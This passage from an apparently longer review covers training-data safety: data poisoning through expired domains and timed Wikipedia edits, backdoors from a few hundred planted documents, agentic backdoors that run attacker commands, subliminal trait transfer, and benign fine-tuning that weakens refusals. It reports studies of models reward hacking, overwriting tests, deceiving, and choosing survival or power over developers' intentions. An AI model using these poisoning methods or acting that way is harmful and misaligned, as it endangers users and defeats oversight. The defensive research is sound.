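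Without correction, a model trained on 10% 4chan text was more toxic than one trained on C4 alone, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 out of 100 on one test. Weak steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes, lowered the 4chan model's score to 16.3 but the C4 model's only to 36.3, and the two predicted ordinary text almost equally well. The 4chan model's advantage was large with one common form of later training (27.5 against 38.9) and small with another (37.6 against 39.3). Beyond 10%, more 4chan text made steering less effective.

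Their explanation is that a model needs enough examples of toxicity to represent it separately from other things. If each concept *i* corresponds to a direction *v*ᵢ inside the model, its entanglement is

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*,

which is highest when another concept points almost the same way or exactly the opposite way. In a toy model with 12 features and only four dimensions to hold them, a rare feature became less entangled as it got more training data. Pushing a model away from toxicity then disturbs less of everything else. This also fits the finding by Longpre and colleagues that toxicity filtering weakens recognition.

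The result also complicates the use of source ratings. Few developers would call 4chan a reliable source, but its text was useful in this experiment because it was so offensive.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that toxicity and dangerous knowledge are different problems. A model can tend to be rude, or to try to help with harmful requests, without knowing any precise facts, and it may have to understand such behavior to avoid it. A laboratory method consists of precise facts that appear in few documents, so a model that never reads those documents is unlikely to work it out. They offer this as a hypothesis, but results from image models are consistent with it. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that models trained without any unsafe images still produced unsafe images, apparently by combining elements of safe ones. If the distinction holds, Li and colleagues' result supports keeping some offensive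 text in the training data, but not instructions for making a pathogen.

### How much help a model gives

A hazard filter is worth its drawbacks only if the knowledge it removes would have helped someone do harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and leading AI models with the safety classifiers off, and the others had only the internet.

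Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This counts against the fear that a chatbot can turn a beginner into a virologist. But too few people finished for the trial to detect a modest benefit, and there were signs of one. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A pooled estimate made after the fact suggests AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

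Computer-based tasks gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet and, on some measures, experts. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the AI group was 4.16 times as accurate as the internet-only group. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial may therefore have been held back by a lack of practical skill, which document filters don't affect and trained biologists already have. Much stronger models have also appeared since mid-2025. The trial weakens the case for filters aimed at beginners using the models of that time, but it is little evidence of what a skilled person could do with a current one.

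### What developers record

Developers say little about how they filter out hazardous content. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned removing harmful content from pretraining data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is more specific than some. It describes removing sexual and other "not safe for work" content and sensitive personal data, categories that would not cover a paper on making a virus more transmissible. It leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future work.

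Some developers score safety separately from quality. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the Chinese company Alibaba labelled more than 30 trillion tokens for educational value, field, domain and safety. Separate labels let a developer find documents that are both educational and unsafe, which a single quality score can't identify. The report doesn't define "safety" or describe what the team did with documents that scored badly on it.

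Developers can also score safety separately from other qualities, but then use all the scores to make a single decision about whether to keep a document. *CuraWeb* (2026), a method for selecting web text, scores each document for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, but treats all four as measures of text quality. It removes any document that falls below the threshold on at least one of them, which cut the collection from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. This rule prevents good writing from making up for a poor safety score, but someone who sees only which documents were kept can't tell whether a missing one was dangerous or just badly written.

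## Tampering with reputable datasets and websites

A developer can approve every item in a dataset and still train on different content if the items change between approval and download. Approval usually attaches to a name, such as a web address or dataset title, so it carries over to whatever later appears under that name. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed how little it would cost to exploit this.

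### Names that outlive their owners

Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. Nothing guarantees that an address still serves the image it served when the maintainer listed it, so a developer who relies on the maintainer's decision to include that image may download a different one.

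The content at a web address can change because the address has a new owner. A website's owner has to keep paying for its domain name, and if the registration lapses, someone else can buy it. When Carlini and colleagues checked ten image datasets in 2022, between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images listed in each dataset had addresses at expired domains. For $60, an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, roughly 41,000 or 75,000 images. COYO-700M was already vulnerable when it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had lapsed in that time.

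The researchers bought some of the expired domains and logged requests for the missing images, without serving any. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have tampered with. They then replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen picture as they intended 60% of the time.

Wikipedia has a different weakness, because AI developers train on snapshots, copies of the whole encyclopedia made at regular intervals. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, which is a large part of why readers can rely on the site. But if a false edit is live at the moment of copying, it stays in the snapshot even after a volunteer removes it. The copying schedule was predictable, so attackers could have timed their edits to it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that malicious edits could have reached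 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot, though they add that bans and limits on rapid editing would probably have kept the real figure well below that. The estimate was higher for 22 of the 35 other languages they studied.

A site can also serve a stranger's words without any change of owner, as Google's policy on guest pages recognises. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text planted in readers' comments would end up in a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of a sample of web pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed a standard set of filters:

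0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

That looks small, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the collection whose filters they used. Those filters score whole pages, so a comment is more likely to pass if the article above it is good. A trusted site can also redirect visitors to an untrusted one, which matters mainly for agents and is covered in a later section.

### What a matching hash proves

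Carlini and colleagues recommend cryptographic hashes for image lists. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The maintainer publishes the hash *H*(*x*) of each image *x* next to its address. The developer's software computes *H*(*x*′) for the image *x*′ it receives and discards the image unless the two hashes match.

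After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets began publishing hashes. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to the most popular download tool, and Wikimedia acknowledged the snapshot problem. But three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Publishing hashes isn't enough on its own, since two older face datasets already had them and almost no download tools checked them.

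Strict checking is also wasteful. Of the 3.3 million images in the Conceptual Captions dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Websites often resize or re-encode images, so a hash check would have thrown out 1.8 million images, almost all of them probably harmless. When the researchers searched the dataset for signs of tampering, they found one domain where both the owner and the images had changed, and the new owner was serving advertisements.

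A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of danger. A match proves only that the file is the one the maintainer hashed, so it is no evidence of safety. If someone planted a harmful image before the maintainer computed the hash, the image will still pass the check. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier research that found pornography and racist slurs in LAION-400M, and any such image would also pass as long as nobody had altered it. With a matching hash, any reader of the bird-flu papers, including one who wanted to misuse them, could be sure that the methods section was exactly what the laboratory wrote.

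For Wikipedia, the researchers suggest delaying the release of each snapshot and applying any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. From past edits, they estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would let moderators catch 90% of malicious edits rather than 50%, leaving a fifth as many in the snapshot. Unlike a hash, a delay gives people time to judge the content. A delay works only for edits that a moderator would notice and recognise as bad, so a subtle change to a little-read article could survive.

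Neither remedy works for a general web crawl, which has no trusted original to compare against and no moderators. A developer who uses such a crawl should expect it to include some planted documents, and needs to know how many are enough to do damage.

### How few documents are enough

Earlier research mostly assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data. If so, larger models would be safer, because an attacker would have to plant more text in their larger training sets. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The rest, all at the two smallest sizes, got half or double that amount. The researchers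 mixed into each training set 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Ordinary tests tend to miss this kind of hidden response, called a backdoor, because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens, but this did not protect them. One reason may be that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

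Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. In a similar test, they trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 planted examples were enough for a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes. Outside contractors often write fine-tuning examples, and a dishonest one could plant a few dozen. Dishonest raters could corrupt a reward model in a similar way, which a later section covers.

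### Why 99.999% clean may not be clean enough

These results make it possible to test a reassuring claim. Suppose someone certifies that 99.999% of the documents in a training set are clean, and that the set has 260 billion tokens, as it did for the 13-billion-parameter models. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. If all documents are about that long, then

260 billion ÷ 1,680 ≈ 155 million documents,

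155 million × 0.001% ≈ 1,550 bad documents.

That is about six times the number that sufficed in the experiments.

The calculation assumes that ordinary web pages are about as long as the planted ones, although they would have to be six times as long before the number of bad documents fell to 250. More importantly, it assumes that at least 250 of the bad documents work towards the same effect. If all 1,550 were unrelated scraps of spam, they would not create a backdoor. A developer can't tell from the certificate whether the bad documents work together, because it gives only a percentage. The figure of 250 also comes from one simple behaviour, in models much smaller than today's largest.

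The set would have to be more than 99.99984% clean to contain fewer than 250 bad documents, and a larger set would have to be cleaner still. At the original 99.999%, Alibaba's collection of more than 30 trillion tokens would contain about 180,000 bad documents. Nobody has shown that 250 would be enough to affect a model trained on that much text, but if the required percentage stays fixed, the number of bad documents can keep growing with the set.

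Spot checks miss planted documents as easily as they miss other rare hazards. A random sample of 10,000 documents would have less than a 2% chance of including even one of 250 planted ones. Because a source's reliability is an average, a source with a very good record can still contain enough planted text to create a backdoor.

### When the percentage does matter

Later experiments do not support 250 planted examples as a universal threshold for backdoors. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to make a 4-billion-parameter model misuse its tools after a trigger. The number of planted examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 examples, and success became common only from about 1,000.

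More complicated behaviour may also need more documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted text in pretraining data to make an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. Most of their tests used about 500,000 planted documents, or 0.1% of the training tokens. When they cut this to 2,500 documents for one trigger, the share of prompts that produced the command at least once in 32 attempts fell from 20% to 1.4%. That result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that planting ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues did may have little effect on what an agent does.

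For some kinds of damage, the percentage is the better guide. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, used fine-tuning data to give models a general liking for a chosen subject, such as Catholicism. A dataset with 2,000 planted examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, so doubling the number without changing the share gained nothing. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the loss of overall quality when a fraction *ε* of the training tokens is corrupted. They defined the loss as the relative rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts clean text, and found that it roughly follows

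Δ(*ε*) ≈ *C* × *ε*ᵃ,

where *C* and *a* depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. In this formula, what matters is the corrupted fraction.

A plausible explanation is that clean data counteracts general changes to a model's behavior. Every ordinary example affects how well the model writes, and many affect its opinions, but hardly any contain an attacker's trigger. If that is right, a dataset that is 99.999% clean protects well against a general decline in quality but much less well against a backdoor.

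### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Further training after pretraining can weaken a backdoor that an attacker planted. Souly and colleagues gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The backdoor faded slowly when they continued pretraining on clean text. As a stand-in for safety training, they also used examples that taught the model to answer German questions in English, and the backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought it below 30%. However, those examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose examples to counter it.

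Hu and colleagues put their models through a fuller sequence of clean training, including practice at using a command line. With 0.1% of the tokens planted and the more effective of two triggers, the finished agent with 0.6 billion parameters produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 13.1% of prompts. The share rose to 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 92.7% at 4 billion. The poisoned models did as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary tasks, so testing their abilities would not have revealed the poisoning.

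Graf and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning removed more of the effect from the larger model, the opposite of the trend Hu and colleagues found. Their planted comments favoured one company over a competitor. At the highest dose, the comments made a 1.3-billion-parameter model 19 percentage points more likely to prefer that company, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. In a 65-million-parameter model, the shift fell from 18.6 points to 7.4. Both trends may be real, because Graf and colleagues planted a general opinion, whereas Hu and colleagues planted a response to a trigger. All of these models are small, so neither trend can safely be assumed to hold for the largest ones.

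### Looking for planted text

If neither trust in the source nor later training fully protects a model, a developer can try to find the planted examples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test that mixed 100 planted examples with 5,040 clean ones from a set of mathematics problems. Three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged quality tried to find them. Most versions of these detectors found none, and the best missed more than half.

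Draganov and colleagues gave some of their filters much more help. For example, they told one filter, a language model, what the target was and exactly how the attack worked. None of the 11 defences they tested consistently stopped the attack, partly because the planted text looked like ordinary short answers (see the next section). Results for images with captions are more encouraging. *TraceGuard* (2026) looks for patterns that a group of planted examples share, and it reduced the effect of a range of attacks across 19 test configurations. But it can remove harmless examples from a clean dataset, and attackers who know how it works may find ways around it.

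Better records of where data comes from would help. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the articles they appear under, and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously. They also propose comparing copies of a page from different dates to flag text that visitors have added since the last crawl. These measures would make it harder to plant text, and developers wouldn't have to judge whether each passage is harmful. Hu and colleagues also want developers to track where pretraining data comes from, but they think checking an agent's commands before they run is more practical, since no one can guarantee clean data.

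### Attempts outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets and found no evidence that anyone had already used expired domains to poison them. People have since organised openly to plant false text. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group devoted to the practice gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026. Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can repeat a page it has just retrieved, so the error doesn't show that planted text had changed a trained model.

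Companies often build on models that somebody else has trained, which exposes them to a further risk. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that tampered model files, like tampered datasets, can cause coding agents to run malicious code. A hash can confirm that a model file hasn't changed since its publisher released it, but it can't detect a backdoor that was present at release.

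## Text that is harmless to read but harmful to train on

Text that is safe for people to read can still be harmful to train a model on, even if no attacker planted it. In experiments, some models behaved worse after training on texts like an article about an AI system that cheats, a list of random-looking numbers, or a set of helpful answers to everyday questions. A filter for abuse or dangerous biology would let all of these through. So developers have to consider what a model will learn to do from a text, as well as whether its source is reliable and whether it could help a reader do harm.

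### Documents about AI that misbehaves

A model learns to predict the text it trains on. If much of that text describes AI systems that cheat or deceive, the model may do the same when a developer has it act as an AI assistant.

Researchers at Anthropic published a preliminary test of this idea in January 2025. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues study reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They had a model write two sets of documents about it. One set described a fictional setting in which Claude often hacks its rewards, and the other described a setting in which it never does. Neither set contained a worked example, and both used the relevant keywords about equally often, so any difference between models trained on the two sets should come from what the documents claimed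 about Claude.

The researchers trained several pretrained models further on one set or the other, then gave them tasks likely to elicit cheating. One of the two most capable models had a reward hacking rate of 4.7% before this training, 9.1% after training on the first set, and 3.5% after training on the second. The other showed a similar pattern, but one model in the series showed no increase, and the researchers don't know why.

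As a side effect, the reassuring documents raised the share of the same model's responses that reasoned about how to maximise reward from 0.5% to 2.2%, compared with 7.3% after the first set. Some of these documents argued that following the user's wishes is the best way to maximise reward, which probably caused the increase, and a filter that kept documents with a good moral would have kept them.

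Later training removed the worst effects. The researchers tried several realistic kinds, and each brought attempts to overwrite a program's tests back to roughly zero. Deception also returned to normal, except that one kind of training left deceptive reasoning slightly raised, at 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Small increases in reward hacking remained, though some may be due to chance. A further experiment suggests that ordinary tests can miss a lasting effect. After some later training, models showed very little focus on reward. But in a toy environment that rewarded cheating, those that had trained on the first set reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

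These documents were fiction, and the first set had 150 million tokens, so the study can't show what a modest number of accurate reports would do. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Alignment Pretraining* because they also tested existing web text about AI. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they used a blocklist to filter out most discussion of AI, including stories about hostile machines, which removed about 9% of the pretraining data. Two others got the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved either badly or well.

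The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. One action was misaligned, meaning that it would serve the AI system's own survival or power against its developers' intentions. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any later training.

| Training data | Scenarios that the synthetic documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
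| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The first two rows suggest that real writing about AI led the model to make worse choices. The blocklist removed both research papers and science fiction, so these results don't show how much the accurate reports contributed. Each row also comes from a single training run, and the model only picked between two written options, which is very different from acting.

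Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Many of the good examples describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so a filter that searched for talk of AI deception would probably remove them too.

All four models then received the same further training, including safety examples. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unfiltered data. The model trained on extra bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to correct, as in the experiment with 4chan text. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted.

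### Clean data from a flawed model

In the experiments on AI misbehaviour, a filter could at least have searched for the topic. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case in which there is no topic to find. A model can pick up a trait from another model's output even though the output has no apparent connection with that trait. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the procedure:

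1. Researchers give a model, the teacher, a system prompt (standing instructions) which says that it loves owls.
2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune another copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the owl instruction.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

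The student often names the owl. The effect also occurs with code and written reasoning, and with worse traits than a fondness for owls.

Follow-up studies have used controls to rule out the possibility that training on any numbers would do this. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also trained students on numbers from a teacher with a neutral system prompt. The internal shift that the animal instructions produce hardly appeared in these students. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, likewise compare each student with one trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

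Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation, which depends on the teacher and student starting from the same parameters. A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose the teacher got its trait from a small change *Δ* to those parameters. Let the matrix *J* describe how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *JΔ*. A small training step of size *η* that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's changes the student's parameters by

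*S* = *η* *J*ᵀ*JΔ*.

The overlap between the two changes is

*Δ* · *S* = *η* |*JΔ*|²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the prompts are about. If the two models started from different parameters, each would have its own *J*, and nothing would guarantee a positive overlap.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the explanation assumes a single training step, while real training takes many. The explanation also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, where the instruction changes the teacher's input but not its parameters. Blank and colleagues help explain this case. They found that the instruction works much like a steering vector, a fixed quantity added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed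 the vector from the teacher while it produced numbers, the student picked up almost none of the trait.

### When the trait passes on

Researchers disagree about how fragile subliminal learning is. Most experiments use LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, and in 12.9% when there was no system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%.

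Training all of a model's parameters can also produce the effect, contrary to the earlier claim that only LoRA does. Tang and colleagues showed this in a small model, and Feng and colleagues found that full training needs far more data than LoRA. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher told to love cats, the fully trained student named the cat 3% of the time, while the student with the smallest LoRA add-on named it 87% of the time. Both students saw the same lists, so no one could have predicted the difference by inspecting the data, however thoroughly.

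A shared starting model is also less strictly necessary than it first appeared. Tang and colleagues found transfer between models with different starting parameters, though it was much weaker. In one family of small models, 97% of students that shared a starting model with their teacher ended up with a stronger preference than every control student, and the typical increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting parameters and the order of training data both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

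Students that shared a starting point with the teacher no longer had an advantage when they learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token instead of from its text. These were mostly very small models with simple preferences, but a developer shouldn't assume that a teacher from another model family is safe.

Filtered data sometimes still contains signs of a bias. In the *Phantom Transfer* experiments, the planted examples were a biased teacher model's answers to ordinary instructions, after filters had removed any that referred to the favoured subject. Feng and colleagues report that later work found subtle traces of the preference, which people and language models could often identify, so a better filter might have caught them. Lists of numbers leave much less room for such traces.

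In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous trait by fine-tuning teacher models to give harmful responses in one kind of task, such as medical advice. The teachers then answered harmless prompts, and another model screened out any bad answers. Training on the remaining answers raised an 8-billion-parameter student model's rate of misaligned responses to test questions from 6.7% to 57.6%.

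The screening model may have missed some bad advice, so a second experiment, with mathematics problems, is stronger evidence. The training text was the dataset's own correct solutions, so no filter could have found a fault in it. The misaligned teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next token, but the student's rate of misaligned responses still rose to 21.8%.

Conversely, a well-behaved teacher restored good behaviour in a misaligned student, even when the teacher scored text from the harmful data that had caused the misalignment. Askin and colleagues conclude that the safety of this kind of training depends on the teacher as well as the content.

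### Helpful answers that weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards even when both the data and its source are sound. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions with helpful answers. On 330 harmful requests, the share of responses that got the worst harm rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a similar dataset, raised the share from 4.5% to 23.9%.

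Newer models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five harmless datasets. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Training on Alpaca weakened refusals in every model, while training on school mathematics problems or medical exam questions mostly didn't. One model that had refused to explain how to rob a bank began to list the steps after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, but still refused after training on the same number of mathematics problems.

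Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuned models with weakened refusals still contained the information that a request was harmful, but it no longer led as reliably to a refusal. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes still separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly in all 138 versions. At the last token before the answer, however, the probes typically missed 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals.

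Other results are mixed. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that the same mathematics problems substantially weakened refusals in a Llama model that had barely changed in Cao and colleagues' tests, so the details of training probably matter. On *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, two medical models scored lower than the general models they came from (4.50 against 5.60, and 4.85 against 6.40). But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with general counterparts and found fewer safety violations in seven of the medical models, about what chance would produce.

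*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that toxicity detectors can remove openly harmful examples, but usually miss examples that seem harmless but weaken safety. A developer can instead estimate how each example would change the model. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on 100 harmless examples. In one model, attacks succeeded 83% of the time after training on randomly selected examples. When the researchers chose examples whose effect on the parameters conflicted least with safety, the rate fell to 54.2%, which is still high.

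Harmless training data can be selected in ways that make a model easier to attack. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on specially selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of attacks on audio models from below 10% to as much as 87%.

### Mistaking clean text for a sound source

Subliminal learning shows that it is a mistake to infer from harmless content that its source is sound, which is the reverse of the error described in earlier sections. A developer makes this mistake when they carefully screen another model's output but never check the model itself.

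A filter for harmful content can't replace a record of where training text came from. Number lists from a teacher model told to love owls pass the same format and content checks as lists from an ordinary teacher model. A record of which model wrote each list, and under what instructions, would show which is which.

Statistics can sometimes reveal the bias. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists that copied only how often the biased teacher used each number. In one family of small models, these lists passed on 40% to 92% as much of the preference as the originals did, but in another family they passed on at most 36% as much. So a whole dataset can have a measurable bias even when every list in it looks normal. But to recognise the bias, a developer has to compare the dataset with ordinary lists from the same model, which requires knowing which model wrote the dataset.

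The provenance record for training data also needs to include every model that shaped the training, whether it wrote the text or only supplied probabilities. In Askin and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the solutions were respectable, and the harm came from the model that scored them. A label that named only the author of the solutions would have missed that model. A later section describes how a system could carry such labels.

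Even a complete record won't help a developer avoid a flawed teacher if nobody knows about the flaw. If someone discovers it later, the developer can use the record to find every model that learned from that teacher. For data like Alpaca, though, neither a source label nor a hazard label would show that there is a problem. The developer has to test the model again after fine-tuning to find out whether it now answers requests that it used to refuse.

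## Feedback from vetted contractors and experts

Fine-tuning gives a model examples to imitate. Human feedback then teaches it which of its own answers people prefer, so the people who give the feedback become another source for developers to vet. Vetting can show that raters are qualified, honest and careful, but such raters can still prefer harmful answers if nobody asked them about harm or if the whole group misses the same danger.

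### From hiring to a reward model

AI developers often find raters through contracting firms. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how one such firm, Mercor, hired a former content marketer whom the report calls Katya. An AI interviewer asked about her CV. She then had to sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. On her first project, hundreds of people wrote sample questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal. Nobody told her whose model she was training. On her second project, she judged how well a chatbot had followed its users' instructions and whether its tone was suitable.

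Checks like these help a firm confirm that Katya is who she says she is and that she is doing the work, but they wouldn't show whether she could recognise dangerous medical advice.

The standard way to train on people's judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, describe the steps that follow fine-tuning:

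1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater picks the better one by some criterion, such as which is less harmful.
3. The developer trains a reward model on many of these choices, so that it learns to give the chosen answer a higher score than the rejected one.
4. The original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

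If *r*(A) is the reward model's score for answer A, the usual formula for the third step is

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If A scores one point higher, a rater should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 1 and 0 give the same prediction as scores of 101 and 100, so no particular score marks the point at which an answer becomes safe. The raters' choices also don't show whether an answer is safe. A rater might pick the more polite of two answers that both recommend a dangerous dose of a painkiller, or the clearer of two safe answers. In both cases, the developer learns which answer the rater preferred, but not why.

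A reward model can learn to give dangerous answers low scores if raters often compare them with safe answers and choose the safe ones. If most comparisons pair two safe answers or two dangerous ones, the model can learn little from the raters' choices about where answers become dangerous.

Written criteria like the ones on Katya's first project can preserve more information, since "does not recommend a dangerous dose" can be a separate line. But the developer loses that information by adding up the lines and keeping only the total.

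### How employers judge raters

The simplest check on raters is to give several people the same items and see how often they agree. Two people who guess will sometimes agree by luck, so statisticians often use measures that correct for this. On these measures, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Employers can also mix in test questions with known answers and drop raters who get too many wrong. This works only where somebody already knows the answer, and any oversight by the person who wrote the answer key will affect the scores, so a rater who notices a danger that person missed will lose marks.

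The Dawid–Skene model, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates each rater's accuracy without an answer key. It starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority's choice. It estimates how often each rater departs from those answers, then works out the answers again, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. In the simplest case, with a yes-or-no label and the same error rate in both directions, a rater who is right with probability *p* gets the weight

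*w* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

That weight is about 2.2 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.4 for someone who is right 60% of the time, so one good rater outweighs five weak ones. Weighting raters this way improves on counting votes when they vary in skill, but the model assumes that they make mistakes independently.

### When every rater misses the same thing

Suppose three raters label answers as harmful or harmless, and each is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

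0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2%.

Now suppose that all three raters are wrong on the same 5% of items. These might be accurate answers about virology that look helpful to anyone who doesn't know the field. Weighting the votes differently can't correct those labels, because no rater gave the right one. Hiring more raters with the same background doesn't help either, since the majority can still be right on at most 95% of items.

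If each rater is still right 90% of the time overall, they must be right on 94.7% of the other items. Their majority is right on 99.2% of those items, or 94.2% of the whole set. The shared blind spot therefore raises the majority's error rate from 2.8% to 5.8%.

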